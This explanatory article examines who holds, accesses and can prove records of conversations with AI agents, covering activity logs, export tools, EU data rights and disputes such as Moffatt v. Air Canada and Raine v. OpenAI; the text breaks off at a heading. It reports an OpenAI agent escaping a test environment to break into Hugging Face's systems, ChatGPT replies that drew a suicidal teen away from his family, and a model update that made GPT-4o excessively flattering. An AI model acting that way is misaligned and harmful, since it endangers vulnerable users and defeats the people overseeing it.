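# Who should hold and access transcripts of conversations between people and AI agents

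## What does the record of a conversation with an AI agent contain, and who has a copy?

A conversation with an AI agent leaves written records, often held by several companies. The term "AI agent" covers chatbots such as ChatGPT, which mostly answer in text, and systems that also use tools and accounts to act for people, such as by sending email or paying for an order. The record most people know is the transcript, which contains the visible messages from each side, in order. There is usually also an activity log, which adds hidden instructions, the model's working notes, its use of tools and the time of each step. Customers use these records when they dispute what a company's agent promised them. Families, courts, police and safety investigators want them for other reasons. The records also contain some of the most private things that people write down.

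A conversation with an AI agent usually involves two kinds of company. A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the AI model. A deployer, such as an airline with a customer service chatbot, offers an agent to people, often using a provider's model.

### What one refund request leaves behind

Suppose a customer asks the chat agent on a retailer's website whether they can still return a coffee machine they bought five weeks ago. The agent replies that the return falls within the policy and that a $180 refund is on its way. The customer sees only these two messages, but the retailer's and the provider's systems have produced much more data about the exchange.

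The retailer's software logs the customer's message with a time and a session number. A filter, often a smaller model, may check the message for abuse and record a verdict. The software then assembles a longer text for the main model. It starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the retailer that customers normally do not see, such as a rule to offer store credit before cash. The software adds passages from the returns policy that seem to fit the question, then the conversation so far, and sends the whole text to the provider.

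The provider's model may first write a reasoning trace, the text in which it works out its answer. Users often see only a summary of this text, or none of it. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to other software, in this case to look up the order. The retailer's software runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model writes a second tool call asking for the refund. The retailer's payment company makes its own record of the refund. Another filter may check the draft reply before the customer reads it. If the agent has a memory feature, the application may save a note that this customer returned a coffee machine. Each step also carries metadata: timestamps, identifiers for the user and the session, and the version and settings of the model.

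*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of each component. Components include the code around the model, called scaffolding, and any second model that checks the first. Consumer services also record details of the device. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser type and settings, and the date and time of each request. Much of this is not visible to the user. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column on privacy policy, compares chatbot architecture to a Matryoshka doll and warns that rules written only for "inputs" and "outputs" may miss some of the risks.

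Even a complete activity log can lack important facts. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had or how the browser on their own machine was set up. The state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it, may need a separate record.

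### Who holds each part

The provider of a consumer chatbot is also its deployer, so one company holds nearly all of the record. With the retailer's agent, two companies each hold part of it. A personal agent works through the user's own accounts, so the user's email host, the shop and the bank also hold traces of its activity.

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, and they can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the store also uses an agent to respond, each side will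 have its own activity log and won't see the other's.

The table shows who is able to keep each part. A company may keep less, depending on its settings, contracts and retention period (how long it keeps a record before deleting it).

| Part of the record | Consumer chatbot | Retailer's agent on a provider's model | Personal agent (OpenAI's Dots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | Provider; the user sees them in the account | Retailer; provider, as far as the retailer passes them on; customer, if they save a copy | OpenAI; the user; any messaging service that carried them |
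| System prompt | Provider | Retailer; provider, when it arrives with a request | OpenAI |
| Retrieved documents and data | Provider; the original source | Retailer; provider, for the passages it receives | OpenAI; the connected app that holds the original |
| Reasoning trace | Provider; the user may see a summary | Provider; retailer, if the provider returns it | OpenAI |
| Tool calls | Provider | Provider, for the request; retailer, for the request and its execution | OpenAI; the user can review the steps |
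| What the tool did | Provider; any outside service it used | Retailer; payment company | The shop, bank or email host; OpenAI, for what its browser displayed |
| Filter decisions | Provider | Each company, for its own filters | OpenAI |
| Stored memories | Provider; the user sees some of them | Retailer, if its application saves any | OpenAI |
| Model version, settings, timestamps | Provider | Provider; retailer, for its own software and clock | OpenAI; outside services, for their own clocks |

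According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the model's provider "observes only what crosses its API boundary". The API is the channel through which a deployer's software sends requests to the model. For each request, the provider can log the input, output, time, session and account. The agent's tools run elsewhere, and the deployer may change material before sending it, so the provider's log may not show everything the user wrote or the tools did.

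Two logs of the coffee machine conversation can both be accurate and still differ. The provider's log can show that the model generated a request for a $180 refund, but only the retailer and its payment company can show whether any money moved. If the retailer's software translated or shortened the customer's message on the way, the provider's log accurately records what the model received but not what the customer typed. If a filter replaced the model's draft, the provider's log contains a sentence that the customer never read.

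Outsiders affected by an agent's actions see a different part of what happened. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it from its own evidence, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in the test. Chocron and colleagues report that no one traced the attack to OpenAI until the two investigations connected, because there was no standard way to identify OpenAI as the provider from the attack traffic.

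They propose linking such split records with a planted marker. An authorised body places a distinctive string where the agent will read it, such as an invented return code in a support message, and asks the provider to search a narrow window of its logs for that string. A match identifies the session and the account. The method works only if the provider keeps logs and cooperates. It cannot work when a deployer runs a model on its own machines, because the deployer holds the whole record and no outside provider has a log to search.

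Dots move some of the evidence off the user's own devices. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, works through connected apps and starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the dot's browser keeps separate cookies, browser data and signed-in sessions, so a user who searches the history on a laptop won't find the dot's visit to the shop. The shop has a session signed in under the user's name and may not be able to tell whether a person or a program was using it. Each visit doesn't leave its own approval either, because the user approves a saved login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to the security news site Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes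 a separate check before a dot acts, and the outcome of that check should also be in the activity log.

More than one company may hold copies of the same material. Users can reach a dot by text message, Slack or Teams and can connect it to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. The messaging services may keep the messages they carry. OpenAI may also copy data from connected apps. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, quotes an OpenAI help page as saying that connecting Gmail, Calendar or Drive to ChatGPT may create an indexed copy of the content, which then stays in sync. OpenAI could therefore have a copy of the retailer's refund email before the user asks about it.

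### Why the model cannot serve as its own record

Large language models are "stateless", as Zweifel-Keegan puts it, meaning that they retain nothing of an exchange after producing an output. A chatbot can follow a long conversation because the application supplies the earlier messages again with each new one. If the application has saved nothing, a customer who has lost the transcript cannot rely on the agent to report what it said last week. The model may still produce a fluent account, but it will have composed it on the spot, with no record to consult.

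Memory features are less useful as a record of a conversation than their name suggests. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) describes an early version, in which a tool called "bio" let ChatGPT write short notes that the application placed in the model's context in later conversations. Such a note might say that a customer prefers refunds to store credit, but it would be poor evidence of what the agent promised in a particular conversation. ChatGPT's memory can now also refer to past chats, but the summary that users can read is high-level, and an OpenAI help page says that it does not necessarily include every detail or source the feature can draw on.

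Putting the original question to the agent again fails for a different reason. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

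where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance enters. Suppose the reply has reached the length of the return window and only two continuations are possible: "60" days, with a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1, and "30" days, with 30%. Three customers in ten would then read that a five-week-old coffee machine is too old to return. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, and the shorter window would still come up about one time in six. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier continuation wins practically every time.

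Ezell and colleagues say that to reconstruct an exchange, investigators need the complete inputs, the exact version of the model and the system around it, the same runtime environment, and settings such as the temperature and the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. A customer using the chat window controls almost none of these.

The system may also have changed since the first conversation. Ezell and colleagues describe two such changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which made it excessively flattering. In May, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who repeated a question after one of these changes was asking a different system with the same name. A rerun can show that an agent is capable of giving a certain answer, which may be useful,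 but the stored record is needed to establish what it told this customer.

### Custody, access, deletion and proof

Owning a conversation can mean having any of several powers, which different parties can hold. Custody is physical control of a record, including the practical ability to keep, alter or delete it. Access is permission or legal power to read or copy a record that someone else may hold. The right to decide whether a record is deleted can be separate from custody, since a user can have the right to make a company erase a record, and a company can have a duty to keep one it stores. Finally, someone has to be able to show that the record is genuine.

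Companies hold most consumer conversations, though there are exceptions. *Dear diary*, an article from the security company Kaspersky, describes a feature called Computer History in the ChatGPT app for Mac. The feature keeps a detailed log of what the user does on the computer and stores it in an ordinary text file, so the user holds the log, and anyone else who can open the file can read it.

Xcelcor explains that Dots users can select a task in the Activity view and see each step the dot took, while the underlying record stays with OpenAI. For ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that works from screenshots, an OpenAI help page says that a limited number of authorised staff and service providers may view a user's content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs this access. Users may see less of their own record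 than these staff and providers do. OpenAI's help pages, as Xcelcor quotes them, tell users that they "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories".

Deletion controls tend to affect only one copy at a time. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT ends future access to the app's data, but conversations that already used the data remain until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's retention page. Turning off memory does not delete past chats. For Google apps, users remove the connection, the chats and the saved memories separately, according to another OpenAI page. None of these settings affects the shop's order history or the payment company's record.

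Having a copy of a transcript lets someone read, copy and delete it, but does less to help them prove what was said. The customer with the coffee machine may have a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake. The retailer can export the chat from its database, but it controls that database, could have edited the record, and has $180 at stake. A matching entry in the provider's log would strengthen either version, because a forger would have to change records at two companies. The customer cannot check the provider's log alone, and the provider may be able to identify the retailer's account but not the individual customer.

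## How does control of the record decide a dispute over what an AI said?

Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger, was in much the same position as the customer with the coffee machine. The airline's chatbot had told Moffatt that they could get money back, the airline would not pay, and Moffatt had a screenshot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in February 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers went through the evidence item by item, showing how much weight each side's records carried.

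### The refund that a chatbot promised

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that the policy did not apply once travel was complete. Moffatt bought a flight out for $794.98 and a flight back for $845.38 (amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars), and applied for the refund on 17 November.

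On 5 February 2023, after weeks of correspondence, Moffatt emailed Air Canada the screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The screenshot had therefore led to a written admission before the tribunal saw it, and Air Canada did not later dispute what the chatbot had written.

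Air Canada produced very little evidence of its own. It filed a screenshot of part of the bereavement page but gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers mentions no transcript or activity log from the airline's systems. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract that sets the terms of its fares, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers replied that a company using a contract as a defence has to provide it.

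Nobody gave the tribunal a record of the fare. Moffatt said an Air Canada employee had quoted about $380 each way by telephone. The airline denied "each and every" allegation in general terms but offered no other figure, although it was in the best position to know its own fares. Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the airline had held back evidence because it would not have helped its case, and accepted the $380 figure.

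The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point and awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (The fares and taxes he lists contain two $10 errors in addition, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should apparently have been $670.88.)

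The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and Hedley (2024), a law academic, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis in a mailing-list post. The tribunal can also accept evidence that a court would exclude, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. In a stricter forum, against an opponent who contested the screenshot, Moffatt might have needed to prove that it was genuine.

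### If Moffatt had saved nothing

Moffatt had the burden of proof, which in a civil case usually means persuading the adjudicator that a claim is more likely true than not. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had only their own account of the chat, while Air Canada had a web page stating the opposite rule. Rivers could still have believed Moffatt. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, which is consistent with having read about a 90-day window, and Rivers did treat Moffatt's conduct as support for another part of their story. But a passenger who had misunderstood the web page might have done the same.

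Without Moffatt's screenshot, the airline probably would not have made its admission either, since its representative would have had nothing to respond to. Moffatt also could not have counted on the chatbot repeating the same answer, because Air Canada planned to change it.

The case would then have depended on Air Canada's log. If the airline had produced the log, it would have replaced the screenshot as evidence. If the airline had withheld it, Rivers could have drawn the same inference he drew about the fare. But an adjudicator draws that inference when a party fails to provide evidence "without sufficient explanation", and Air Canada might have explained that it never stored the chat, or that it deleted all chats after 30 days and nobody had complained by then. An airline certainly knows its own fares, but it may well not have kept a particular conversation. I expect many customers without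 a copy would lose at this point, even if they remembered the conversation accurately.

### Two readings of the same conversations

Both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) have the conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents found the chats by searching his devices after his death, and they sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, filed by Jay Edelson and colleagues, quotes the chats at length. In it, they argue that without their search, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". Other families have had less of the record. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, drew in its complaint on chats that he had posted to social media, according to Courthouse News.

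The Raines' extracts show a chatbot that drew their son away from his family. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Five days before his death, he told it that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. It answered that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to draft a suicide note.

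OpenAI responded in a court filing on 25 November 2025, arguing that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death (Carrier Management, 2025). Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also cited messages in which he described suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT and said that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam.

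The two sides disagree much less about the text than this exchange suggests. The complaint concedes that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers, though it calls them "perfunctory". Adam's father saw such messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. The two sides disagree about how much those messages mattered when ChatGPT went on discussing suicide. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement. If Torney is right, OpenAI's figure of 100 might do little for its defence even if it is accurate.

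More than a year later, no court has settled the matter. In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The families were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared, and the litigation could last for years.

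### Selective quotation

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the Raines' lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats "that require more context". A complaint has to be selective when, at the peak, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day, but selection can change how a message reads. In one much-quoted reply, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version that Adam chose to show him, and ended with "Still listening. Still your friend." Tuquero reports that the whole reply was 384 words long. The complaint quotes 39 of them. The other 345 might soften the passage or make it worse, and someone who has only the complaint cannot tell which.

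OpenAI's figure is also selective. The total of 100 directions to seek help doesn't show when ChatGPT gave them or what it wrote next. A warning in December would count toward the total even if it did little for Adam because ChatGPT gave him practical help in April.

Others have counted different things in the same conversations. The Raines' complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post, using account data from the family's lawyers, found 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of the method by which Adam died. The Post's 74 and OpenAI's 100 may both be right, because OpenAI also counted directions to trusted people. The 1,275 mentions are hard to interpret because a message pleading with someone not to kill themselves also mentions suicide.

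Courts have a partial remedy for selective quotation. Under section 356 of California's Evidence Code, when one party puts part of a conversation in evidence, the other may introduce the rest of what was said on the same subject. US federal courts have a similar rule. These rules help only a party that has the rest of the conversation or can get it. If the Raines had found a few screenshots but not the account, OpenAI alone could have decided which other messages to present, at least until a court ordered it to disclose more.

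The public has less access than either side. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In an update of 17 December 2025, it said the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. Later that month the full conversations were still not public, according to a Washington Post article that Currier (2025) reproduces. Outsiders had to judge the case from passages and totals that one side or the other supplied.

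### What the law offers a party without the record

A party who lacks a record can ask the court to make the opponent hand it over. Lawyers call this disclosure, or discovery in the United States. It works best when the party can identify the conversation by date and account and enough is at stake to justify the cost, which is rarely true of a claim for an $800 refund.

A disclosure order cannot bring back a deleted conversation, so courts can also penalise a party for destroying evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep a record it should have kept because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, and the information is not available elsewhere. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The heaviest sanctions, such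 as telling the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. In California's state courts, where the Raines sued, section 413 of the Evidence Code lets a judge or jury take wilful suppression of evidence into account.

These rules leave a large gap for chatbot records. A company that deletes every chat after 30 days, before anyone has complained, usually breaks no duty to the other side and faces no sanction. A prompt written complaint can therefore help even a customer who saved nothing, because once the company knows that a particular conversation may matter in a legal case, deleting it becomes harder to excuse.

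### The European Union's rules on withheld evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) attaches a specific penalty to withholding evidence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. A family with a claim like the Raines' could use it. Articles 9 and 10 work as follows:

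1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This is a lower standard than proving it.
2. At the claimant's request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets and the interests of other people. It can also require a party to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which could matter for a long activity log.
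3. The defendant can ask for evidence too, if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim. A family may have to hand over what is on a relative's phone.
4. If the defendant fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective.
5. The claimant still has to prove the harm and the causal link. The court presumes the link once the defect is established and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption on that point.
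6. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This gives a company a strong reason to produce a conversation it holds. If it refuses, the claimant no longer has to prove the defect, which is often the most technical part of the case. Someone who has no copy may still struggle with the first step, because they need some evidence before they can get more. Medical records, messages to friends or a single screenshot might be enough, depending on the court. The articles also don't require companies to store conversations, so a company that deleted a chat on an ordinary schedule can answer that the chat is no longer at its disposal.

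The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which leaves the burden of proof on the injured person and has no comparable disclosure rule. A chatbot launched earlier could still come under the new rules if a later software update changes it substantially, because the new directive's recitals treat such an update as a new release.

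Each member state must also write the rules into its own law by the same date. Germany's justice ministry began this process in September 2025 by publishing a draft act. The deadline matters to claimants because a directive alone does not bind one private party in a lawsuit against another. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured user may not get the presumption.

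### What a complete record leaves open

The Raines would have had no case if they had not found the conversations, and Moffatt's would have been much weaker without the screenshot. To that extent, control of the record decides who can hold a company to account. It has much less influence on the questions that remain once a court knows what the AI said.

Causation is the hardest of these in the Raine case. Both sides can cite the transcript, which contains Adam's account of earlier suicidal thoughts as well as ChatGPT's replies. But it cannot show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or he had never used it. Causation was easier to show in Moffatt's case because there were few steps. Moffatt read that a refund was available, bought tickets and asked for the refund, and Rivers accepted that they would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

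Even a complete transcript cannot settle whether a company owed someone a duty of care, because that is a question of law. Rivers found such a duty in the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. It is less clear what a chatbot company owes to a user in crisis, or to a stranger whom a user harms. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman, who used ChatGPT, was planning and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

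Fault depends largely on records other than the transcript. In their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI's filters flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that no system ever stopped a conversation. They also allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son Adam used, to a week. In an amended complaint, they allege that five days before releasing the model, OpenAI dropped a rule telling ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The parents could find Adam's chats on his devices, but they will need the company's files to prove what the filters recorded at the time and why OpenAI changed its rules.

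## What can users see and download of their own conversations?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people with personal accounts download their conversations, so most of these users don't need a slow and expensive lawsuit to get a transcript. The files can contain more than the chat window shows, but large parts of the activity log are missing.

### What the export tools deliver

ChatGPT users who export their data receive a ZIP file with their chat history and "other relevant account data", according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Business and Enterprise accounts do not have the export option.

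*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the ChatGPT exports of 300 users, whom the researchers paid to request and donate their data. The exports contained both sides of each conversation, with the time of each message and the name of the model. Separate files covered the answers users had rated, the links they had shared, and the images and documents that they had uploaded or ChatGPT had made.

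The files also include some tool calls. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the exports of 80 of these users and found calls to "bio", ChatGPT's memory tool, which had saved 2,050 notes. In 96% of cases, they detected no request from the user to remember anything. About half of the notes contained psychological information, for example that a user feared failure in career decisions. Users who opened the file could therefore read some of the conclusions ChatGPT had drawn about them.

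*chatgpt to markdown.models*, by the developer difegam, documents further items in the export, including web results, code output, error messages, the user's custom instructions and blocks labelled "thoughts". It describes these blocks as summaries of the model's reasoning, but difegam's *Data Models* calls them the "internal reasoning chain", so it is unclear how much of the reasoning trace users get. OpenAI can change the export format at any time, and a post on its community forum, *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, complains about one such change.

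Claude's export contains conversations, account data and voice recordings, but not the original files the user uploaded, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. People on a Team or Enterprise plan can export their own chats only if an owner of the organisation has switched the option on. Anthropic does not let users load the file into another personal account, but OpenAI does, according to its *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*.

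Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* lists chats, generated media and uploads as data that users can download. Users can schedule repeated exports, which would help someone who wants copies before any dispute begins. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025) describes an export containing 2,448 separate pairs of prompt and answer, each with a time but with nothing to show which pairs belonged to the same conversation. An answer such as "yes, that applies to you as well" means little without the messages before it. Google may have improved the format since then.

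| Part of the record | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes, but ungrouped in the 2025 test |
| Files the user uploaded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name of the model | Yes | Not listed | Absent in the 2025 test |
| Tool calls | Some, including memory, web and code | Not listed | Not listed |
| Reasoning trace | Summaries, possibly more | Not listed | Not listed |
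| System prompt | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Decisions of safety filters | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

"Not listed" means that neither the help pages nor these tests mention the item. It may still be in the file.

The companies hold more than they list for download. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "model thinking steps" and screen captures from a remote browser among the data Google collects. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five chatbot services and found that safety scores may persist for seven years.

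A company can also have a copy of a deleted or temporary chat that the user can no longer see. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the history, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, so the export probably omits them. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

### Customers of a company's agent

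The customer with the coffee machine has no account with the provider, so they can't use any of these tools. The retailer decides whether to email a transcript, show past chats in the customer's account, or let the conversation disappear when the window closes. If it disappears, the customer may have to rely on a screenshot, as Jake Moffatt did.

A customer in Europe can demand a copy of their conversation under data protection law. The request should normally go to the retailer, which is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. The provider usually processes the data on the retailer's behalf and has to help it respond. If the customer chatted without logging in, the retailer may not know which session was theirs, but an order number and the time of the chat could identify it.

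### Access and portability in the European Union

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The first copy is free, and the organisation must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex. The right is not limited to what a download button provides. In its guidelines on access, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts such tools only if they don't limit what people receive. It also expects organisations that keep data very briefly to make sure they don't erase it while a request is pending. Otherwise, a company that keeps temporary chats for 72 hours could delete a requested chat weeks before its response was due.

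Two 2023 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help people who want a transcript. In a case against the Austrian data protection authority, the court held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, including whole documents where a person needs them to understand it. A company that sent only the user's half of a conversation would struggle to meet that standard. In *FT v DW*, a German dental patient wanted his records to bring a claim against his dentist, and the court held that he did not have to give a reason for his request. A passenger collecting evidence against an airline does not have to give one either.

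The European Commission wants to narrow this second point. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts read "abuse", that could affect people who want a transcript for a refund claim. The privacy group noyb opposes the change. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* reports that companies failed to answer 83.5% of access requests properly, and that over 70% of data protection officers think such rights create no significant workload. Noyb brings complaints against companies, so it may see more bad responses than usual.

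Article 20 adds a right to portability, which lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format and move it to another service. It covers only data that the person "provided", and only where the organisation relies on their consent or a contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, observed behaviour, such as an activity history, counts as provided, but what a company infers from it does not. A user's prompts are therefore portable. The note about someone's fear of failure probably is not, although they can still obtain it under Article 15. It is less clear whether the model's replies are portable.

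Under both rights, a copy must not harm the rights of others, which can include a company's trade secrets and other people's privacy. If the retailer's agent retrieved another customer's order by mistake, the retailer should remove that customer's details before sending the log. Under the GDPR's recitals, such concerns should not lead a company to refuse all information.

### Whether the rights reach the hidden parts

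Article 15 covers personal data, so whether users can see part of a log depends largely on whether that part is about them. The Court of Justice has not decided this for an AI agent's log, but it has ruled on similar material. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments. In *YS* (2014), it held that the legal analysis in an official's note on a residence application was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant in the same note were.

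A reasoning trace can contain both kinds of material. Suppose the retailer's agent wrote that the customer "sounds frustrated and will probably accept store credit", and then worked through the returns policy. The remark looks like the examiner's comments in *Nowak*, but the policy reasoning looks more like the analysis in *YS*, and the retailer could argue that it may leave that part out. Filter scores attached to a user's messages also seem to be assessments of that person, or at least of what they wrote.

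A system prompt that is the same for every customer is not about any of them, so Article 15 does not normally entitle a customer to a copy. The exception for automated decisions might help, because a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision made without human involvement has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, though not necessarily the algorithm. If an agent refused a refund because of a rule in its system prompt, and the refusal was significant enough, the retailer might have to explain the rule but not hand over the prompt.

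The same judgment requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to show it to the regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the two sides' interests and decides whether the company can withhold it.

Users can also ask who has looked at their conversations. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the court held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not the employees' names. This rule seems to cover OpenAI's logs of staff access to ChatGPT agent content.

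### What happened when people asked

People can get the ordinary transcript, as the 300 donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues did. About half lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not usually apply, so those donors depended on OpenAI offering its export tool there too. Requests for anything beyond the transcript have been less successful.

The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes one such request. The commission is OpenAI's lead data protection regulator in the EU because the company has its main EU establishment in Ireland. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for any of their personal data used in training, among other things. Unsatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland. On 16 October 2024, OpenAI sent a copy of the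 data it held, 16 months after the request but only three weeks after the Irish regulator wrote to it.

OpenAI then explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and found no instance of the complainant's, but it could not find every passage about them. The complainant did not reply to the regulator's last message, and the regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn without ruling on whether OpenAI's answer was complete.

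Two other complaints have left that question open. In an Austrian case, OpenAI answered an access request in June 2024, but noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* says the answer "still seems to be not complete". A month later the Austrian regulator exempted an OpenAI letter from inspection. The privacy researcher Olejnik complained in Poland in 2023 and reports never receiving a comprehensible answer about what data OpenAI held. Olejnik had asked to see data, but at one point the company tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating information about the researcher. The Polish proceedings were still open in August 2026, according to iubenda's *OpenAI GDPR Compliance*.

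Delays are also common outside AI. CNIL (2026), the French regulator, found that an unnamed company took 20 months to answer one request fully, after nine interventions by regulators. In that time, a chatbot company could have deleted a conversation on its ordinary schedule.

### California and other states

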